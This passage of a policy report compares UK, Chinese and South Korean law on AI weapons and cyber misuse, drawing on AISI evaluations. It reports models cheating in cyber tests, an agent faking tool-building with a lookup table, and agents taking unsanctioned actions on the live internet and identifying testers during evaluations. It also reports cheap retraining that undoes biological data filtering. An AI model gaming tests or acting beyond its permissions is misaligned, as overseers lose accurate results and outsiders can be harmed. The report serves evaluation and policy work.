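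The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025. AISI announced no newer study of novices in biology in its posts up to late October 2026, so its best public evidence on uplift predates every model released in 2026.

### Can a coding agent rebuild a biological tool?

AISI's newest biology results, from October 2026, are about specialised tools. Developers of tools with dangerous uses may keep them on their own servers and let only vetted people use them, an arrangement called managed access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of tools that predict how an emerging virus will behave, which help vaccine developers but could also help someone design a more harmful variant. Managed access relies on outsiders not being able to build a copy easily.

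*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested that assumption. The researchers gave coding agents a description of a published tool and asked them to build and train their own version. Each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the scientific paper, and worked for up to 12 hours with one graphics processor and no internet access. A separate computer then scored its tool on material the agent hadn't seen.

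The researchers chose three tools of increasing complexity. The simplest designs molecules. Its code is secret, and they don't name it for commercial reasons. ProteinMPNN proposes a protein sequence that should fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The code for both is public. The researchers tested only one function of each tool and gave every agent three attempts per condition, 72 in all.

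The table gives the average score with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score on the same measure.

| Agent | Molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The first column measures the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid. It is less alarming than it looks, because a tool could produce only valid molecules and still be useless for finding a drug or a poison. Muthupandiyan and colleagues say that validity doesn't establish biological activity. The ProteinMPNN result is more substantial because the agents had to recover real protein sequences, but the scores above 100% mostly mean that an agent concentrated on this one measure.

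No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well only because it built a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60%, but almost all of their structures lacked one of the two main building patterns of natural proteins. The time limit may partly explain the failure, since the original developers' training code scored 0% after 12 hours on the same hardware.

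Some of the agents' success may come from memory, since ProteinMPNN dates from 2022 and its code may have been in their training data. An AI judge found clear signs of recall in 7 of the 72 attempts and possible signs in another 17, mostly on ProteinMPNN. A tool too new to be in any model's training data might be harder to rebuild.

An average attempt still cost only about $13 for the molecule tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. By comparison, dozens of academics worked on an open copy of AlphaFold2, a system for predicting protein structures.

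The most useful result for managed access is that giving agents the full paper, rather than just the abstract, raised their average score on ProteinMPNN only from 84.5% to 92.2% and made no consistent difference for the other two tools. Publishing less detail about a dangerous tool might therefore offer little protection, though this is less certain because the agents may have memorized ProteinMPNN.

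Every agent did receive the training data. Collecting and cleaning such data is a large part of building many tools, so someone without it would be much worse off than these agents were. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code isn't enough by itself to control a tool, and that governments and developers should look further into controlling data. That seems right for a tool trained on rare or confidential measurements, but controlling data would do little for one trained on a public protein database.

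### Removing viruses from a model's training data

A developer could also publish a tool but leave dangerous material out of its training data, as TC260 recommends for weapons data in China. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI researchers helped write, tests how well this works. It compares protein models trained with and without proteins from viruses, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

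The filter was fairly selective. In one test, a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, and the score is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. For the largest model, filtering lowered the average score by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements and had almost no effect on 186 non-viral sets. However, most of the loss was in one virus family, and the filter made almost no difference for some others.

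The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. Even the largest model recovered its lost ability with at most about $80 of computing time. The retraining took 14 to 24 exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). That is less than 0.5% of the compute used in the original training, which was about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP by the standard formula, and about one four-millionth of South Korea's threshold.

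Filtering looks similarly cheap to undo in language models, although it resists retraining better than safeguards added later. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already has suitable data could do the retraining on a model with 6.9 billion parameters for less than $100.

Lack of skill used to be another obstacle to the retraining, but coding agents now supply some of that skill. For this reason, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that developers of dangerous biological models need more than filtering, and recommends access programmes that verify each user's identity. These programmes can't cover models whose weights are already public. For those models, filtering still forces an attacker to spend some money and effort, but a government shouldn't assume it will stop them.

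### Measuring cyber skill in human hours

AISI can test cyberattack skills directly, because a practice computer is safe to break into. Its main set has 96 short tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. Apprentice tasks suit someone with one to three years of experience in cybersecurity, and expert tasks suit someone with ten or more.

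In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice cyber tasks. Two years later the best models solved half of them, and one had begun to solve expert tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI describes the trend in one number, a "time horizon", using a method from METR. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and for over a third of the tasks it has timed real experts. It then uses a model's results on short and long tasks to work out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

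The horizon has grown roughly exponentially:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and it published the new figure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that May. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

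AISI stresses that the curve describes past results and doesn't predict future ones. The slope depends on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups get similar figures. METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimated 5.7 months since 2024. All three groups use METR's method but different tasks, so their estimates are only partly independent.

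The method was already reaching its limit by May. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than the 4.7-month trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so those tasks can't show how much further its ability goes.

AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, which lowered the scores. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

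Cheating, by contrast, can inflate a model's score. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its lookup table of proteins. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

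Attacking a company is harder than solving separate puzzles because each step depends on the one before. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, to test whether models can carry out such an attack. The attack has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

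In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

The newer version was probably better, because it also completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Luck alone could explain the difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts, since the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates overlap widely (about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and 26% to 88% for 6). Both versions had the same product name, and a regulator that had tested only the first would have missed the newer one's results.

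AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has directed it and given it access. It made no claim about larger or better-defended networks. Nobody defends the simulated network during the attack, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. At a real company, a good security team might need less than an hour to remove an intruder who set off alarms. AISI plans to add active defenders to later tests.

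Some sceptics think the alarm about Mythos was overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence of what the models can do, because the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that testers switch off, and serious attackers don't usually announce which tools they used.

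### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Defenders have some time to prepare if only closed models have the strongest cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

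The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 of the short tasks, and on the simulated network it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model when it was released. V4-Pro's gap on long attacks is therefore more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on.

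AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a gap of similar size in its own tests. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities, not just its cyber skills, similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, before its weights were public, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. The table combines figures from AISI's earlier tests with those in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

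| Model | Type | Average progress through the 32 steps | Full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open-weight | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open-weight | 17 | 1 |

On average, Kimi K3 got about as far through the attack as a closed model from five months earlier. It completed the whole attack once, only about three months after a closed model first did. It was well behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result. The best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

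GLM-5.3 came a month later, and Z.ai at first held back its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) put the planned delay at two weeks, which is very little time for a water company to update its systems. AISI's estimate predates GLM-5.3, so the gap may have narrowed again.

The models differ in price as well as skill. At the developers' advertised rates, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, a weaker model, for the price of one with Opus 4.6, and may not mind that most of them fail, at least if the target doesn't notice.

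Cheap models make it possible for more people to try an attack, but AISI's tests can't show how many would. The biology results have the same limit. Even if a model makes novices several times more capable, the number of deaths it adds depends on how many of them want to kill people, and a small uplift could be disastrous if thousands do. Estimating how many people have that intent is a job for police and intelligence services, and AISI's published scores don't include an estimate.

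### An incident during testing

In July 2026 one of AISI's cyber tests affected people outside the institute. Testers had set AI agents a security challenge 122 times, using several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took "autonomous, unsanctioned action on the live internet", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for some.

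AISI admitted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, and asked readers to interpret the incident with caution. It had some warning, having reported in April that an agent inside one of its test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and identified a human operator, despite AISI's countermeasures.

On 1 October AISI described security changes it had made to its testing and said more work remained. Removing an agent's internet access keeps it from harming outsiders but also prevents it from doing many of the things a real attacker would, so its score may be too low. AISI and SecureBio ran the biological tools study without internet access and accepted a less realistic test. The simulated networks used to test cyberattack are a reasonable compromise, as long as nothing connects them to real networks.

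The incident also gave AISI a reason to test what models do without permission, whereas most of its tests measure what they can do when instructed. On 28 September it published such a test, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Prosecutors would have trouble holding anyone criminally responsible for an attack that no person had asked for.

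## Criminal, export and materials law as the fallback

The UK's main law against hacking, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, was written for human attackers. Section 1 applies to a person who uses a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing they have no permission. It would not cover a case where an AI agent breaks into a stranger's website during a test, because the agent is not a person and the testers neither intended the break-in nor knew about it. But most attacks do have a person behind them, and that person is guilty even if a chatbot wrote the code.

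Laws on weapons, exports and dangerous materials apply to what someone does or to a particular item, so they can cover someone who uses a chatbot to help make a nerve agent even when no AI rule covers the chatbot. Some people therefore argue that governments don't need rules on AI models.

### Weapons offences

The UK's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Acquiring such an agent is itself an offence, so the police can act before an attack.

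The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 bans using, developing or producing a chemical weapon, among other things. The version for British overseas territories, *The Chemical Weapons OT Order 2005 No. 854* (2005), defines a toxic chemical by the harm it does to people or animals and adds that its "method of production" is immaterial. An AI system's role in planning the synthesis is therefore no defence.

Neither Act fits the developer of that system well, because model weights are not a toxin and a general chatbot is not equipment designed for hostile use. In 2001 Parliament made it an offence to transfer a biological agent that is "likely to be kept or used" for non-peaceful purposes (Better Regulation, *Transfers of biological agents and toxins*, 2001). The person transferring it must know this or have reason to know it, a fairly low standard under which a laboratory that carelessly hands over a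 pathogen could be guilty. But the offence covers only the agent itself, so it does not apply to a company whose chatbot explains how to grow one.

Prosecutors would have to use more general offences against the developer. Under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime if they believe the crime will be committed and their act will help. A developer that thinks one of its millions of users might someday make a weapon does not believe that a crime will be committed.

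Section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000 looks more promising because it bans providing instruction in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. But a court would have to accept that the chatbot's answer was instruction provided by the company. The company could also defend itself by proving that it acted wholly for a purpose other than assisting terrorism, which an ordinary software business should be able to do.

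China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who endangers public safety by illegally making, trading or storing toxic or radioactive substances or infectious pathogens. The Biosecurity Law, which the Tsinghua collection lists among the laws China relies on against AI misuse, bans biological weapons. Its Article 61 also forbids helping others "in any way" to develop or obtain them. That could cover advice as well as materials, but prosecutors would still need a matching offence in the Criminal Law. The closest offence may be teaching criminal methods, which requires intent.

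South Korea's statute on chemical and biological weapons bans developing, making, possessing or using them, as well as supporting or encouraging anyone who does. As written, it covers helpers more directly than the British offences of making a weapon. A prosecutor would still have to show that an AI developer meant to support a weapon maker, or at least knew it might be doing so and accepted that possibility.

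### Hacking tools

Cybercrime law is more likely to apply to the developer, because lawmakers have long worried about people who sell hacking tools. In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an "article" believing it is likely to be used in a computer crime. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so a file of model weights could be one.

The three countries ask for different states of mind:

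| Provision | What it covers | What the supplier must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making or supplying an article for computer crime | Intends criminal use, or supplies it believing such use is likely |
| China, Criminal Law, Article 285 | Supplying tools for breaking into computers, in serious cases | That the tool is made specially for intrusion, or that the recipient is committing intrusion |
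| China, Criminal Law, Article 287-2 | Technical support for online crime, in serious cases | That another person is using networks to commit crimes |
| South Korea, Network Act, Article 48 | Passing on or spreading malicious programs without good reason | That the program is malicious |
| South Korea, Criminal Act, Article 32 | Helping someone commit any crime | That it is helping with a crime; accepting the possibility can be enough |

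A coding assistant does not fit the tool offences easily, because it is not made specially for intrusion and most of its users are programmers. South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that software for posting advertisements automatically was not a malicious program. The judges considered the software's purpose, how it worked and its effect on other systems. Under that test, a general assistant is probably lawful, but malware it wrote for a customer would not be.

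British prosecutors might do better with section 3A if they had good evidence of a developer's beliefs. The developer of a model sold to security firms knows that some customers will probably misuse it. Read literally, the section might criminalise many sellers of dual-use software, so prosecutors have to consider whether a tool has legitimate users. Section 3A would be a surprising way to regulate a frontier laboratory, and the maximum sentence for an individual is only two years.

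A developer faces much greater legal risk once it learns that a particular user is committing a crime. Suppose the police tell a company that one of its customers is attacking hospitals, and the company leaves the account open. In China, judges can presume knowledge under Article 287-2 when a provider continues its service after a warning from a regulator. In Britain and South Korea, the police warning would also be strong evidence that the company knew. The company can avoid this risk by closing the account, which the law should encourage.

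Criminal law's knowledge requirement can discourage testing before release. A developer that tests its model thoroughly and finds that it can break into hospital computer systems has created evidence of what it knew, while one that never tests can honestly deny knowing. A cautious lawyer therefore has some reason to discourage testing, although fear of scandal probably matters more in practice. Compulsory testing would remove the legal advantage of not knowing.

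A developer that publishes a model's weights also knows less about how the model is used. It can't monitor accounts or cut off a customer, so prosecutors would mostly have to rely on what it believed on the day of release. The user who misuses the model is still guilty, but may be hard to find. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University points out that misuse can combine open models, commercial platforms, anonymous communities and black markets, which makes it hard to establish quickly who was responsible for what.

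### Can a model be a controlled export?

Export control can apply earlier than criminal law because a company needs a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad. In all three countries, controls cover software and technology as well as goods, and emailing technology abroad can count as exporting it.

When software or technology needs an export licence, it is usually because it appears on a control list. Britain and South Korea belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on dual-use items, and their lists include software "specially designed or modified" to generate or deliver intrusion software. A model retrained purely to write attack code might meet that description, but a general chatbot with the same skill probably would not, since nobody designed it specially to do this. Like a list of uses, a control list can therefore miss general-purpose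 models.

Weapons-related answers are more likely to count as controlled technology. The British and South Korean lists cover technology for producing certain toxic chemicals and pathogens, so an answer sent from a server in London to a user abroad could be an export. It is unclear whether the exporter would be the company that runs the model or, if an employee in London receives the answer and forwards it abroad, that employee. If the model put the answer together from 20 published papers, the company could also claim the exemption for information in the public domain, even though nobody had assembled that information before.

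All three governments also have "catch-all" controls for items that are not on any control list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the buyer wants the item for a weapon of mass destruction, and in some cases if it only has grounds to suspect this. A British company that sent ordinary model weights to a foreign chemical weapons programme could therefore break the law. These controls work well for deliberate sales to a suspicious buyer, but they rarely apply when the exporter does not know how the buyer intends to use the item.

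Publishing a model's weights mostly takes them out of export control, because British and South Korean controls on listed software and technology generally stop applying once anyone can download a file without restriction. It is less clear whether a developer needs a licence to publish the weights in the first place. A similar question arose in the Netherlands in 2012, when the government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing research on making bird flu spread between ferrets. A court agreed with the government, but an appeal court later set the judgment aside without settling the main question. The case suggests that a government could try to stop a release in advance, though it would have to show that the weights contained controlled technology.

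China could go further by creating a separate export control list for AI models. TC260's Framework 1.0 only told developers to comply with applicable export controls. The controls the Chinese government proposed in October 2026 would cover very large models but be much looser for open-source ones, so a weapons-capable model released as open source would escape the strictest rules. The plan seems better suited to protecting China's technological lead than to keeping models from terrorists, who can download the open-source ones.

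Sun Chenghao, also writing in the Tsinghua collection, wants governments to bring highly capable models under multilateral export controls. He accepts that existing controls mostly serve competition between states, but thinks they still make it harder for unidentified users to obtain strong models. His main example is the American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have controlled the weights of some large models. The framework is a weak precedent because it exempted published weights and the US government announced plans in May 2025 to rescind it.

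Sun's other, more useful proposal is for cloud companies to check the background of customers who train large models on rented computers, much as American exporters have dealt with approved foreign buyers. This would help against a group that wanted to retrain a published model but had no hardware of its own. But the retraining that restored dangerous abilities to filtered biological models cost $80 or less, and no cloud company would investigate every customer who spent that much.

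Britain is trying to update export controls on biology through the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on items useful for chemical and biological weapons. South Korea is also a member, but China is not. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, says Britain has presented papers on AI risks to the group. Over the following year, Britain plans to press for more controls on toxins, equipment and technology, which would mainly affect what an attacker has to buy.

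### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A novice with a perfect protocol for recreating a virus still needs its genetic material. He can order custom DNA from a company, but the company can refuse. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches something dangerous, staff can ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose before shipping the order.

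Screening of synthetic nucleic acids is still voluntary in the UK. The government's 2024 *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses both sellers and buyers, but a seller that ignores it faces no penalty. The minister Vallance (2026) confirmed this in *Genetics*, a written answer to Parliament in February, and said the department was monitoring how many companies followed the guidance.

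British ministers moved closer to making screening a legal duty in 2026. In July the UK government reported that it had surveyed the industry and would decide within a year whether to put the guidance "on a statutory footing". It also promised to look at laws against the dual-use risks of AI in biology, when Parliament had time. The Starmer government published those plans shortly before leaving office, but its successor seems to have kept them. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report from August, cites unnamed sources who said ministers might amend existing laws to require screening. Laboratories would have to check that customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities.

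The same sources said ministers were considering whether to intervene when AI companies work with academic institutions that hold large genome datasets. Intervention could matter more for specialised biological models than for chatbots, because rebuilding a biological model requires the data.

On 24 October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more, much of it in computing credits and access to their models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. That work should reduce the damage from an attack, but the announcement contains no duty to screen DNA.

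British law is stricter about dangerous organisms themselves. According to the British Pharmacological Society, laboratories must notify the Home Office if they hold any of the viruses, bacteria or toxins listed in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The duty falls on whoever holds the material, so it helps inspectors keep track of honest laboratories. A terrorist with a home laboratory will not notify the Home Office, so stopping him depends on the company that sells the DNA.

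China's Biosecurity Law is stricter but covers fewer goods. Under Article 39, organisations that buy listed equipment or special biological agents must register the purchase so that officials can trace it, and individuals may not buy or own them. The ban could stop a lone attacker at an early stage, but it applies only to what the government lists, which may not include a short piece of DNA.

South Korea requires permission to hold the pathogens most suitable for bioterrorism. In April 2025 its National Assembly passed a synthetic biology law, intended mainly to support the industry. Neither South Korea nor China is known to have a general law that makes DNA sellers screen every order and customer, although some sellers in China follow voluntary international rules.

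American rules matter to all three countries because American companies sell DNA abroad and buy it there. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes the Biden administration's 2024 system, which required federally funded researchers to buy from sellers that followed good screening practice. Sellers whose customers had no federal funding could ignore it. A newer American policy has the same gap, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, which calls on Congress to close it. A bill before Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would require sellers to screen.

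If it passed, British and Chinese sellers might have to follow similar standards to keep their American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. This seems more realistic than waiting for every government to agree, but a seller with no American customers could still ignore the rules.

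Compulsory screening would not give complete protection either. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA seller argues that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence to keep its function without resembling anything in the databases. AI could also help someone split an order into pieces that each look harmless. A company that already pays for screening has an interest in making its competitors pay too, but the technical point is sound. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site. No outside company then receives each order, so screening depends on the machine checking sequences itself or reporting them to its manufacturer.

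### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of AI regulation sometimes understate the case for relying on these laws. A DNA seller that refuses a suspicious order stops the customer whether he got his protocol from an American chatbot, a Chinese open-weight model or a university library, which a rule on one developer's model can't do. Governments also don't have to decide how much uplift is too much, and ordinary biology students lose no access to the models.

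Prosecution also deters many people, and it can begin before anyone is hurt. The Biological Weapons Act covers acquiring a toxin, and British terrorism law covers preparing an attack. A government that has these offences and enforces screening properly might reasonably decide not to restrict a model that gives slight biological uplift.

Leaving a model alone is much less reasonable when its uplift is large. Deterrence works on people who expect the police to identify them and who care about prison, so it does not work on an attacker who plans to die. Lu argues that AI also makes attribution harder, so attackers can take greater risks without fearing retaliation. If a model increases the number of capable attackers tenfold, the police have ten times as many people to find, and screening has to work ten times as often.

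Material controls also vary widely by weapon and are strongest for nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium. In the Tsinghua collection, Zheng Lefeng credits three things with keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists: control of nuclear materials, states' responsibility for what happens on their territory, and a consensus among the major powers. He doubts that governments could repeat this for AI, because models are cheap, easy to copy and commercially available. Controlling pathogens instead of models would leave gaps, because some toxins come from common plants, and the UK government is only now reviewing whether to regulate the plant materials used to make them. Someone planning a chemical attack may also find less regulated ingredients that work almost as well as the controlled ones.

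Existing law is weakest against cyberattack. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and perhaps a few dollars of model time, and no supplier can usefully ask for proof of a legitimate purpose. None of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network needed a controlled material that police could have seized. The attacker may also live in a country that refuses to extradite him, and a hospital may be offline for a week before police identify him.

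Even for biology, Britain cannot currently rely on screening instead of rules on models, because its sellers have no legal duty to screen. Ministers could fix this with a fairly short law, which would probably reduce the danger from biological uplift faster than an AI bill could. It would also protect against misuse of models that are already public.

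## Two models taken through the three systems

The same five questions about Models A and B, the two invented models from the compute calculation, have different answers in China, South Korea and the UK. Comparing those answers requires a few more details about the models.

Model A is a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. An American company sells access to it online in South Korea and the UK, but not in China. It is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and it can take over a small corporate network on its own. The company filters out requests that look like hacking.

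Model B is an open-weight model trained with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its Chinese developer posts the weights for anyone to download and also wants to run a public chatbot on the model in China. B gives novices some help with a biological weapon. We assume that 15 in 100 novices using only the internet can write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with 25 in 100 using B.

The table shows the legal position in December 2026. A dagger (†) marks an answer that depends on interpretation because the rule is vague or only a non-binding guideline covers the point. Article numbers in the South Korean column refer to the AI Basic Act unless another law is named.

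| Question | China | South Korea | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Does a listed use apply? | No. The Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China | No (Article 2)† | No list exists; regulators deal with AI in their own sectors |
| A: Does a size or capability threshold apply? | No binding threshold exists | A passes 10^26 FLOP but may fail the other two conditions (Article 32, Enforcement Decree)† | No threshold exists |
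| A: Must anyone test for the capability before release? | No | The developer must assess A's risks if Article 32 applies, but neither the Act nor the decree names a hacking test† | No. AISI tests by agreement |
| A: If a test finds it, who can stop or limit the release? | The developer | The developer, and perhaps the ministry if Article 32 applies (Article 40)† | The developer |
| A: What can be done after release? | Block A if it serves the Chinese public without complying (Interim Measures); prosecute attackers (Criminal Law) | Order a correction or suspension, or fine the developer, if it has breached a duty (Articles 40 and 43)†; prosecute attackers (Network Act, Article 48) | Prosecute attackers (Computer Misuse Act 1990); AISI can publish a warning |
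| B: Does a listed use apply? | No list exists, but the developer must file the chatbot because it can influence public opinion (Interim Measures, Article 17). It need not file the weights† | No (Article 2)† | No list exists |
| B: Does a size or capability threshold apply? | No binding threshold exists | No. B is about 14 times below the line (Article 32, Enforcement Decree) | No threshold exists |
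| B: Must anyone test for the capability before release? | The developer must assess the chatbot, but not for weapons knowledge (Interim Measures, Article 17; GB/T 45654-2025) | No | No. AISI can test the weights once they are public |
| B: If a test finds it, who can stop or limit the release? | Officials can probably refuse the chatbot†, but only the developer can clearly hold back the weights† | The developer | The developer |
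| B: What can be done after release? | Suspend the chatbot (Interim Measures); prosecute weapon makers (Criminal Law) | Prosecute weapon makers (statute on chemical and biological weapons) | Prosecute weapon makers (Biological Weapons Act 1974); DNA sellers can refuse orders, but need not screen them |

### Does Article 32 apply to Model A?

Model A's compute is three times the South Korean threshold, so it clearly meets the first condition. The other two conditions require judgment, and the developer apparently judges first. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a developer must send its safety documents to the ministry within three months of determining whether its model meets the criteria. The most natural reading is that the three months begin when the developer reaches its own conclusion, so a developer that concludes A is not covered would send nothing.

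It also can't easily get an official answer. The list of articles published for the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) includes a procedure for confirming whether an AI system is high-impact (Article 33), but none for confirming whether it is high-performance.

A's developer could argue that A no longer uses the "most advanced" technology because a competitor has overtaken it. It is also unclear whether the condition on widespread harm should be applied to A with its filters on or off. The ministry's draft Notice, as BSA quotes it, defines risk partly by how likely the harm is, and a good filter makes harm less likely. The developer could therefore say that A is outside Article 32 because its filters work. But the developer would then have no duty under Article 32 to check that they work, and AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

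The better reading is that the ministry should judge A without its filters. Article 32 requires developers to reduce risks, and filters are one way to do that. If the ministry also counted them when deciding whether the article applies, a developer could escape the duty by claiming to have already fulfilled it.

If Article 32 does apply, the guidelines call for extensive risk assessment. Eichen reports that developers should look for potential misuse using research, past incidents and red-team tests. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams should assess the risks. The developer should update its record every quarter and repeat the assessment after each fix. A team that did all this properly would be very unlikely to miss A's hacking skill.

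The three-month deadline does not depend on the release date, so model A could be on sale well before the ministry receives the first documents. If the developer later discovers a new risk, it has another month to report it.

If A falls outside Article 32, the ministry has few grounds for using its powers. Shin & Kim explain that the ministry can investigate when it learns of or suspects a breach of the Act's duties, or receives a complaint about one. If someone used A to attack a hospital in Seoul, the attack would be a crime, but A's developer may not have breached the Act, because it had no safety duty under it.

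DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says, more loosely, that the minister can order a suspension or correction "where necessary". An official might try to use that wording to suspend A without a breach, but the developer would have a strong objection.

The duties that most clearly apply to A are about transparency. Its developer must tell South Korean users that the service is based on AI, unless this is obvious, and must label what it generates. So the ministry could cite a clearer legal duty if it objected to a missing label than if it objected to A's ability to take over a network.

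Lawyers disagree about whether the ministry can issue corrective orders before the grace period ends. Eichen warns that it can, while Shin & Kim include those orders in the pause. Both can be right, because the Act gives the ministry the power and the ministry has only promised to use it sparingly. A's developer will probably not receive an order before 22 January 2027 unless somebody is badly hurt.

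### A finding about Model B that the ministry cannot use

If the Korean AI Safety Institute downloaded B the day after its release and measured the uplift correctly, the ministry would know that B is dangerous. Officials could warn hospitals and DNA sellers, but they could not use Article 32 to demand a risk assessment from the developer, because B's compute would still be too low.

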